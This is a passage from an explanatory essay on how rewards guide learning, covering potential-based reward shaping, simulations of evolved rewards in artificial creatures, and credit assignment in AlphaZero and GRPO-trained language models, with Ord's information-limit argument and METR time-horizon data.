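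Suppose the cyclist earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A lap that takes it ten metres closer and ten metres back earns 10 points, and it can ride as many laps as it likes. The remedy is to charge a point for each metre it moves away, so that a lap earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved a general version of this. A designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds a reward for each move from *s* to the next situation *s*′. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the added reward as

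*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor. With no discounting, the added rewards on any route come to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whatever happens in between. No route gains an advantage over another, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that this is the only kind of addition, apart from rescaling the original reward, that is safe in every possible environment.

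Extra rewards of this form can still speed up learning greatly. On the path of ten situations with a reward only at the end, a temporal-difference learner gave situation 1 no credit until the tenth walk. If the potentials rise evenly from 0.1 in situation 1 to 1.0 in situation 10, the learner gains 0.1 for its first step forward and would lose 0.1 for a step back, so it can learn from its first step.

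The same help can come without any extra reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial estimates are the potentials makes the same updates as one that starts with estimates of zero and receives the shaping rewards. On the path, both learners raise their estimate for situation 1 by 0.05 after the first step. An animal born expecting good things near fruit trees could therefore learn in the same way as one that felt a little pleasure when approaching them and a little displeasure when leaving.

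Delay explains why extra rewards are useful, but it doesn't explain why they pull people away from fitness, because rewards of this form would not do that. Some human feelings may partly resemble them. Eating relieves hunger, and growing hungry again is unpleasant, so a day's pleasure and discomfort may roughly cancel out. But a couple using contraception can enjoy sex for decades without later discomfort cancelling the pleasure.

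Evolution could not have relied on the harmless form alone, because it works only if the learner also gets the final reward. If that reward never came, a learner with a starting estimate of 1 for situation 10 would halve it on each walk, leaving about a thousandth after ten walks, and the earlier estimates would fade too. A forager's reproductive results are too few and too noisy to keep her estimates up, so she has to value some rewards for their own sake. The bonus in Rayo and Robson's model is such a reward because it changes which action she prefers, and it helps her only while fat is as valuable as it was to her ancestors. If *s* fell to 0 and the bonus stayed at 3, she would still choose *x* = 5 when *t* = 2, and her fitness would be −2.5 instead of the 2 she would get by wanting only offspring.

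A bonus can also be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to the rewards that preserves the best policies in a given task. Where honey is scarce, an extra-strong taste for sweetness may never lead anyone to a worse choice, and it does harm only when sugar becomes cheap.

Rayo and Robson see the fall in birth rates as incomes rose as strong evidence that people will give up offspring for other things they want. The fall fits their model, in which old desires can misfire in new conditions, but it also fits other explanations, such as people copying the family size of the wealthy, so it does not show that the model is right.

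### A few rewards or many specialised procedures?

Cosmides and Tooby went further and concluded from the missing signal that the mind must contain many specialised procedures. In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (2003), the psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald accept that people could not have evolved as general problem solvers with no inborn goals, because such a person would have no way to tell which problems to solve. But they argue that evolved motives can fill that gap. A hungry child can call for a parent, copy a sibling, stumble on something new or make a plan. Hunger narrows down what is worth trying, and feeling full shows that an attempt worked, so the child doesn't need an inborn method for each way of finding food.

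Their evidence includes the biologist Bernd Heinrich's work with ravens. Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings, a problem that ravens do not meet in the wild. Some birds pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it down with a foot, and repeated this until they reached the meat. According to Heinrich, they solved the problem suddenly, without gradual trial and error. Hunger made the ravens want the meat, but they seem to have used a more general ability to work out how to get it.

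In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, the philosopher David Buller argues that Cosmides and Tooby confuse a solution with the mechanism that produces it. They had joked that a woman who chose a mate by her taste in food would choose a very strange one. Buller replies that a girl could learn to choose both food and mates by copying her elders, and would end up with one set of standards for peaches and another for men. He does think the brain starts with a fairly small number of biases, which it develops as it adapts to its surroundings. For example, newborns seem to prefer looking at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and show no preference for real faces over blobs. Experience then turns this slight bias into skilled face recognition.

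In *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, Tooby and Cosmides (1998) had already answered similar criticism from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro and the psychologist William Epstein. They argued that a method general enough for every problem has to leave out knowledge that helps with one problem but misleads in another. The ideas of belief and desire, for example, help explain what people do but not what rocks do. They also argued that the general methods anyone had specified in detail failed at some tasks that people and animals manage. Shapiro and Epstein had pointed out that one screwdriver can put a screw in or take it out. Tooby and Cosmides replied that this leaves out whatever decides which way to turn it. They accepted that the mind contains both general and specialised devices, so the dispute is partly over how many of each there are.

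Buller's example shows that general learning can produce specialised behaviour, but not where the elders got good standards. Copying spreads bad standards as easily as good ones unless people can tell them apart. The motives Chiappe and MacDonald describe let people do this for goals they can feel themselves reach. But motives are not enough for learning every link between cause and effect, since a sick mouse also needs its inborn tendency to suspect food. This can be a simple bias of the sort Buller accepts, and does not require a separate procedure for each poison.

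Evolved rewards can also guide learning about social behaviour. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) models pairs of animals that repeatedly choose whether to help each other at a cost to themselves. Each animal learns by trial and error, but it inherits four numbers that set how rewarding it finds each outcome: both help, neither helps, only it helps, or only its partner helps. These numbers can differ from the outcomes' effects on its fitness. In the model, inherited rewards that made mutual help pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tended to last once they had evolved, and animals with them could learn to cooperate. Selfish rewards also did well, so evolution could end up with either. The model doesn't show that real animals work this way, but in it a general learner with four inherited numbers can sometimes learn to cooperate without an inborn rule for when to do so.

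The animals in Dridi and Akçay's model already know who their partner is and what each of them did. But the forager has to recognise her brother and judge how hungry he is before pleasure in feeding him can guide her. She might learn to do both by growing up beside him, as Buller's view would suggest, or she might need inborn procedures, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect.

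## What happens when simulated creatures are rewarded with fitness itself?

Programmers can define a simulated creature's fitness exactly and use it as the creature's reward, which nobody can do with an animal. They can also give an identical creature a different reward and see which of the two ends up fitter.

### The best reward for a particular learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this comparison an exact form, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it a year later. They start with a learner that has a fixed way of learning, a set of environments it might be born into, and a rule that gives every completed life a fitness score. A reward function is a rule that turns what the learner senses into a reward. The experimenter gives copies of the learner different reward functions, lets each copy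 live out its life, and averages the fitness scores. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

*r*_best = the *r* in *R* that makes E[*F*(*h*)] largest

Here *R* is the set of reward functions the learner could have, *h* is the complete history of one life, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. The average is over environments and over chance events within each life. The learner responds only to *r* and may never receive any information about *F*.

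One reward function in *R* rewards the learner directly for fitness. If fitness is the number of children, for example, it gives 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The best reward function in *R* leads to at least as much fitness on average as this one, because this one is also a candidate.

This follows from the definition, so only experiments can show whether the gap is large. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so the best reward function may do worse than the fitness-based one in some of the environments. It may also do badly in an environment outside the set.

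### Two boxes and 54,000 rewards

Singh and colleagues tested this in a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, which gives six possible arrangements, and the boxes stay in place for the learner's whole life. The learner can move, open a box, or eat.

A closed box always contains food. When the learner opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the learner must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the learner's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step.

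The learners used Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that estimates the future reward for each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, each giving a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. They averaged each function's results over 200 sampled environments, for a total of at least 10.8 million simulated lives.

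In one version of the experiment, a life lasted 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table shows the best reward function for each version, next to the best reward function that depended only on whether the learner had just eaten.

| What the learner senses | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: eating only | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: eating only |
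|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
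| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward functions favor opening boxes, although opening one adds nothing to fitness. When food is available throughout, a hungry learner gets a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box. In the other version, it gets −0.01 instead of the −0.05 it would otherwise get, and this small difference is enough for it to learn to open boxes.

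In the version with no food for the first 10,000 steps, a learner rewarded only for eating gets −0.01 at every step whatever it does, so it cannot learn that boxes matter. A learner rewarded for opening boxes spends that time learning how to find, reach and open them. When food appears, it starts eating at almost its full rate. The learner rewarded only for eating still has to discover that boxes lead to food, so its rate of eating rises only gradually.

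Learners with the best reward functions also learned to use both boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, longer than the average walk between the boxes, so a learner that goes back and forth eats more often than one that waits. Learners rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

Even the eating-only rewards in the table are carefully chosen. Their small penalty for hunger makes every action the learner tries look slightly worse than the actions it has not tried, so it keeps exploring. A simpler reward function that gave a positive value for eating and zero for everything else did much worse.

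### How much to like a means to an end

A reward for opening boxes can also be too strong. With some of the 54,000 reward functions, learners kept both boxes open more of the time than they did with the best one, but they ate less because they did not stop to eat.

In an earlier experiment, Singh and colleagues measured this balance by putting food in one corner of the same grid and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the learner was not hungry. Drinking itself added nothing, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps.

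The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only one penalized thirst, and performance fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller than 0.04. With a much larger penalty, learners drank so often that they had too little time to eat.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with artificial evolution. His program kept a population of small programs, each of which calculated a reward, and bred new ones from them according to how much their learners ate. The evolved rewards did better in the hungry-thirsty world than the best of the 3,240, partly because they could take values between those on the original list. Adding two or four meaningless variables to the available information slowed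 the search only a little. Selection can therefore find such a reward without anyone knowing beforehand which features of the world matter.

All these experiments count food as fitness, which leaves out most of what makes reproductive outcomes hard to learn from. A meal comes one step after the action that produced it, and a learner can have hundreds in its life. Singh and colleagues remark that they could as easily have called the meal a birth. That is mathematically true, but a creature that gave birth hundreds of times, always one step after the decisive act, would be very unlike the forager. The version with empty boxes comes closest to the forager's situation because it includes a long childhood in which fitness cannot change. An added reward for a step towards eating still helped, even though eating was almost the easiest kind of fitness to learn from.

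### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the learner a fault that experience could not correct. The learner is a simulated bird living on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

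The bird builds a model of its world from experience and plans with it. But it treats what it can sense now as all there is to know, and it does not remember which corridors it has just checked. As a result, it expects worms in places where it has found them before.

| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating a worm | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating a worm, plus a reward for doing what it has not done recently | 408.7 |

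The bird rewarded with fitness itself usually got stuck and did far worse than one that wandered at random. The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The novelty reward was close to zero when the bird repeated an action it had just taken in the same place, and approached its maximum when the bird took an action it had not taken there for a long time. This drove the bird from corridor to corridor, so it searched thoroughly without remembering where it had been.

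A bird with a perfect memory would not need the novelty reward. After eating, it would know that the next worm was in one of the other two corridors, and it would check the nearer one first. If the corridors join at their open ends, moving from the end of one to the end of another takes five moves if they are adjacent and six if they are two apart. Such a bird would eat a worm about every 8.7 steps on average, or roughly 1,150 in its life, even if it were rewarded only for worms. The novelty reward made up for part of the missing memory, but the bird that received it still ate far fewer worms.

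Singh and colleagues concluded that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limits. In the boxes experiment, the limit was a short life. If the learner had lived long enough in an unchanging world, it could have found the best behaviour from a reward only for eating, but the meals it missed while learning lowered its fitness.

A learner with no limits would gain nothing from any reward other than fitness. It would know how likely it was to be in each possible environment, remember everything it had sensed, and be able to work out the results of every plan. If rewarded with fitness, it would choose the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, so no other reward could lead to better behaviour. Rayo and Robson's bonus likewise disappears for a fully informed person.

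Reward shaping could not have solved the bird's problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the bird's faulty model prevented it from ever finding that policy. The bird needed a reward that changed what it was trying to do. Singh and colleagues note that in the boxes world, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its influence lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

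### Creatures that inherit what they like

In these experiments, a programmer defined fitness and chose the winners. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already built a simulated world in 1991 in which creatures simply lived, bred and died. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt it in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* because the original report left out the code and many of the settings.

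The creatures live on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunt them. Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the creature senses into a movement, and its inherited settings change through learning. The evaluation network turns the same information into a single number for how good the present situation is. Its settings are also inherited, but they never change during life.

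If the creature's evaluation rises after a movement, that movement becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it falls, the movement becomes less likely. In the rebuilt version, the signal for a plant rises from 0.5 at a distance of four squares to 0.67 at three squares and 1 on the next square. A creature that inherits a positive weight for plants therefore gets a small reward for each step towards one, before it eats. A creature that inherits a positive weight for carnivores learns just as readily to approach them, and it is unlikely to leave many descendants.

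Death removes evaluations that lead to dying early, but the individual learns nothing from it. In *Artificial Evolution*, from Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, Ackley says he had been looking for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" and had found it in death.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they gave no statistics. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind and stopped any that reached 2,000 steps. The table shows how long the populations lasted.

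| Creatures | Average steps before the population died out |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution and learning combined did best. Their lead over learning alone was only about 60 steps, though that is too large to be chance. Creatures that learned from evaluations that selection had not shaped still outlived those that did not learn. Oddly, evolution without learning did worse than random movement. The short trials may explain some of this. According to Out of Control, the most successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps, so evolution had much less time to work in the new trials.

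The type of learner mattered more than whether its evaluations had evolved. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, populations lasted 1,277 steps on average with both learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone. Even with learning alone, they lasted longer than the populations that used networks with both.

### Food, movement and fear

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, gave evolution much longer and kept the learning method fixed. Their agents are circles that push themselves around a walled area and eat by touching food. Food adds energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. Agents with little energy are more likely to die, and agents with plenty are more likely to have a child. Nobody scores the agents or selects parents, so their fitness is the result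 of births and deaths.

Each agent inherits two numbers, one for how rewarding it finds food and one for how rewarding it finds physical effort. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a copy of its parent's two numbers with small random changes. Its neural network starts from random settings, so it inherits none of its parent's skill and has to learn how to move and eat.

The two numbers started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food had become positive in all five runs and was usually above 4, with a maximum possible value of 10. Random changes alone would not have produced such a consistent direction.

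The reward for effort became slightly negative in three runs, which resembles fatigue and saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns by giving them something to learn from before they have eaten anything. The figures for the average agent support this. It lived about 6,300 steps and ate roughly one piece of food per thousand steps, or about six in its lifetime. Even food was therefore a sparse reward, and a reward for movement gave agents feedback at every step.

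Selection shaped a reward only when the reward made enough difference to survival. In a smaller area, where the same amount of food was easier to find, agents lived about 19 times as long and the reward for food rarely became large. When the simulation included a poor food with a fifth of the usual energy, agents evolved a positive reward for eating it in some runs and a negative one in others. When it included a poisonous food that took away energy, agents in most runs still evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a weaker one than for good food.

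These agents' desires are therefore a rough and partly wrong guide to what helped them survive. Some of these likings may be due to drift, since there were only five runs of fewer than 200 agents each. The likings also persisted because a strong enough liking for ordinary food made up for them.

An animal can learn from eating poor food but not from being eaten. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that also evolved. Prey inherited two more numbers that set how rewarding they found the sight of a predator and of other prey. Each of the five main runs lasted about 10 million steps, or nearly 500 prey generations.

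In three runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya call fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong liking for other prey. The researchers had described an inborn fear of predators as necessary for survival, because an animal can't learn from its own death, but their simulation suggests that a liking for other prey can sometimes take its place.

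In one run, the prey split into two family lines after about 5 million steps. One stayed in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply from predators. The lines coexisted for millions of steps before the more fearful one became more numerous.

Fear was stronger where predators had wider mouths and caught prey more easily. It did not evolve in a world with stationary pits instead of predators, where each collision took away ten units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food supplied. Kanagawa and Doya concluded that active hunters were important for the evolution of fear. However, unlike predators, the pits neither moved nor killed directly, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

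### A reward that counts surviving genes

In all these worlds, the agents pursued food, company or safety, and evolution determined which pursuits lasted. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) removed this selection step in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* by rewarding agents for the survival of their genes.

Their agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They eat one unit of food at each step, can attack their neighbours, and die at the age of 50 steps at the latest. They can have children between the ages of 5 and 40 if they have stored enough food. At every step, an agent receives a reward equal to the number of agents alive, each weighted by the share of its genes that match the agent's own:

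*r* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ + …

The agent itself and an identical twin each have a *k* of 1, and another agent with half the same genes has a *k* of ½. This is close to inclusive fitness, since an agent gains as much from two extra relatives with half its genes as from one extra copy of itself.

Such a reward would stop when the agent dies, though its relatives may live on long afterward. Abrantes and colleagues therefore add a final reward, the discounted sum of the same count over all later steps. If an agent leaves 12 genetically identical relatives, their number never changes, and the discount factor is 0.9, the final reward is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 120.

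Nobody can know this total when the agent dies. The programmer could keep the simulation running and count, but with up to 100 relatives and a discount factor of 0.9, it would take 88 steps to get within 0.1 of the true total. Abrantes and colleagues used the relatives' value functions instead. The agent's final reward is the average of its surviving relatives' estimates, weighted by *k*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent dies and leaves two relatives. One shares 24 of its 32 genes (*k* = 0.75) and has an estimate of 40. The other shares 8 (*k* = 0.25) and has an estimate of 20. The dead agent's final reward is (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20) ÷ (0.75 + 0.25), or 35. An agent that leaves no relatives gets a final reward of 0.

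The relatives' estimates include what will happen after their own deaths, because each relative will also receive an average of its survivors' estimates when it dies. Information about a family's success in later generations can therefore pass back through successive deaths, much as temporal-difference learning passes credit from one situation to the one before it.

### What the agents learned

In the simpler version of the world, agents from five families reproduced by copying themselves, so any two agents were either identical or unrelated. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to have children, and violence within families rose as relatives met more often. Next they learned to spare relatives and attack strangers. Finally, old agents that could no longer have children let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on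 half of their stored food.

The reward explains the killings within families in the last stage. An agent aged 45 can add at most five points to its family's total by staying alive until 50. If its food allows a relative to have one more child who lives for 30 steps, the family gains 30 points, before discounting. Blocking attacks within a family made the family smaller at this stage but larger before it, so the agents had not learned to use these killings to their genes' advantage until the last stage.

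Abrantes and colleagues compared their method, in which creatures learn during their lives, with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy without such learning. CMA-ES creates many random variations of a network, scores each by the size of the family it produces, and moves towards the best scorers. The creatures that learned ended up with larger populations, longer lives and more births. When the researchers put the two best families from each method into the same world, the CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly.

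The researchers attribute the difference to how much information each method uses. An evolution strategy reduces a whole run to one score, while a learner uses every step. But CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which the competitors also change, and its families had settled on a way of grazing in formation that worked only when no other family was present. It was also the only alternative tested, and it was tested only with a small network in the simpler world. The experiment shows that learning from a fitness reward can beat one form of evolution without learning, but it does not compare the fitness reward with inherited rewards like those of Kanagawa and Doya's agents.

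### What the simulation supplies

Abrantes and colleagues say their reward is possible only in a simulation because it comes from outside the agent. The simulation also gives their agents several other things the forager lacks.

| | Simulated agent | Forager |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising kin | It senses how closely related each agent in view is | She has to work it out from cues such as growing up together |
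| Counting gene copies | It gets an exact, weighted total at every step | She hears of some births and deaths among her relatives |
| Time to a first child | As few as 5 steps | About 20 years |
| Lives to learn from | Agents in 400 worlds running at once train the same few networks | One |
| News from after death | Its relatives' estimates enter its training | None |

The number of lives is probably the most important of these. An agent dies within 50 steps, but the network that controls it keeps learning from all the other agents that share it, and every newborn starts with what the network has already learned. The learner is therefore a family line, or a whole population in the version with sexual reproduction, and its learning spans many lifetimes.

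Animals are not born with what their parents learned, but a programmer can easily create simulated creatures that are. Out of Control describes another experiment by Ackley and Littman, with about a million individuals, in which some populations passed on improvements they had acquired during life. On complicated problems, these populations found solutions almost twice as good as those found by populations that passed on only what they had inherited.

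Even with these advantages, Abrantes and colleagues sometimes replaced the fitness reward with one for food. Their "sugary reward" rewards an agent for the food that it and its relatives collect at each step, weighted by *k*. It sped up training, and they used it for their main account of the four stages. The same stages appeared with the fitness reward, but more slowly and less smoothly.

They explain that a family that gathers food badly takes a while to lose members to starvation, so the number of living relatives lags behind the behaviour that changes it. The lag is a few dozen steps at most for an agent that starts with ten units of food. They still consider the number of living relatives the more correct reward because it describes exactly what they want the agents to achieve, whereas food is a good guide to that only in such a simple world.

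## How do AI systems learn from a single reward at the end of a long task?

Simulated creatures can receive a reward at every step, but AI developers often reward a system only at the end of a task. The system can still learn because it makes thousands or millions of attempts and because programmers have found ways to credit or blame the earlier steps for the result.

### Wins and losses at chess

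A well-known early example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017 and which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. The programmers gave it the rules but no human games, and its only reward was the final result: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in twelve hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips in parallel.

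A game with three possible results provides at most 1.6 bits of information to learn from across dozens of moves. AlphaZero dealt with this by combining a value function with a search. For any position, its neural network produced a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimated how the game would end.

Before each move, AlphaZero ran 800 searches. Each search followed a line of promising moves until it reached a position it had not yet examined, usually long before the end of the game. The program then included the network's value for that position in the average score of every move on the line. Moves with better averages got more of the later searches, and AlphaZero mostly played the moves it had searched most.

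After each game, the program adjusted the network to reduce this error for every position:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the final result, and *v* is the network's estimate of it. *π*(*a*) is the share of searches that went to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability the network had given that move. The first part pulls the estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the shares from the search.

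Suppose a blunder on move 20 leads to a loss on move 60. Early in training, the loss counts equally against all the loser's positions, including the good ones. Over many games, the values become accurate for positions near the end, where few moves remain to affect the result. The search can then avoid moves that lead to those lost positions, which makes the values of slightly earlier positions more accurate too. Eventually, the search finds a bad value soon after the blunder, so AlphaZero can learn to avoid the mistake without waiting for move 60.

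Credit moved back in a similar way along the path of ten situations, one step per walk. AlphaZero could move credit back faster because it could try a move and take it back in an exact copy of the game.

### Several attempts at the same prompt

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Many then give it tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and reward it only for the final result. One attempt may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning. If the model works as an agent, the attempt also includes turns in which it takes an action, such as running a search, and reads the result.

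Developers could train a second network to estimate the value of each half-finished attempt, as AlphaZero's network did for board positions. But Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that one of similar size takes a lot of memory, makes training unstable, and gives biased estimates when the only reward comes much later. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided the second network with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

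In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, the text that sets the task. Each attempt *j* earns a reward *R*ⱼ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*A*ⱼ = (*R*ⱼ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each failing attempt gets −0.58. GRPO applies the same adjustment to every token the model wrote in that attempt and limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

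This is a form of the policy-gradient method that uses the group's average as the typical score. Comparing each attempt with that average removes one kind of confounding, because all the attempts start with the same question and the same model. Without this comparison, training would strengthen whatever the model happened to do on easy questions.

Like other simple policy-gradient methods, GRPO still strengthens the mistakes in a passing attempt and weakens the good steps in a failing one.

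Tan and colleagues describe another problem with comparing every step to the group's average. Suppose the model passes a question 25% of the time, but one attempt finds the right document at turn 10, raising its chance of passing to 90%. GRPO still compares the later turns to the 25% average, so it gives them too much credit.

### At most one bit

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calculated how little a model can learn from a single pass or fail at the end of a task. The result gives one bit of information if the model passes half the time. At any other pass rate, the result is easier to predict and gives less.

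| Chance of passing | Information from one attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 bits |

Pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and Ord estimated that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pre-training, when the model can predict most of the text.

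Ord looked at published figures for the length of reinforcement learning attempts. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and a May 2025 version used about 23,000. OpenAI's o3 model used 16 million tokens, including those it read, on software tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that it wrote about a million of these.

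| Training | Tokens written per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, early | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, late | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reasoning problems | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| Long software tasks | About 1 million | Less than 0.000001 bits |

Ord cautioned that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial marks, which carry more information than a pass or a fail, although he doubted that a model could use more than a few bits of them. He added that some bits are more valuable than others, since a pass or a fail is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment has very little value.

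The calculation also counts only the reward, not the error messages and documents that the model receives during an attempt. A pre-trained model can use that information because its earlier training helps it pick out the parts that matter.

### Did progress slow down?

Ord attributed the success of reinforcement learning to its narrowness. It can produce great skill at the tasks developers choose, but he expected less improvement in other areas and fewer surprising new abilities. His example was a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses against a child.

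He also expected the method to become too expensive. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. When the model used 100 times as much computation to answer questions, its score in a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

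Developers could afford to scale up reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, doing ten times as much adds only 9% to the total bill. Once the two cost the same, doing ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times higher. Ord thought that 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning might improve models by another jump or two, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

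The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence was thin because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts. Another training algorithm had improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale, and developers had probably found better and more varied tasks since o1. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score.

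Progress on long tasks has sped up since Ord wrote. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Ord cited a doubling every seven months, which would make horizons about 3.3 times longer each year. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

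The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

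These figures are evidence against the expectation that few bits would mean slow progress. They do not test Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning alone, because models also improved through better pre-training, longer reasoning and better tools. The one-bit limit still holds, so a learner gets at most one bit from a pass or a fail, whether the task takes 27 hours or one minute.

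His expectation of uneven progress has held up better. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same gain.

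Work inside AI companies is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon does not show which tasks people can delegate to AI, since some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Outcome rewards are not very informative at that success rate, because the result of an attempt with a 98% chance of passing provides only 0.14 bits on average.

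### Self-Credit

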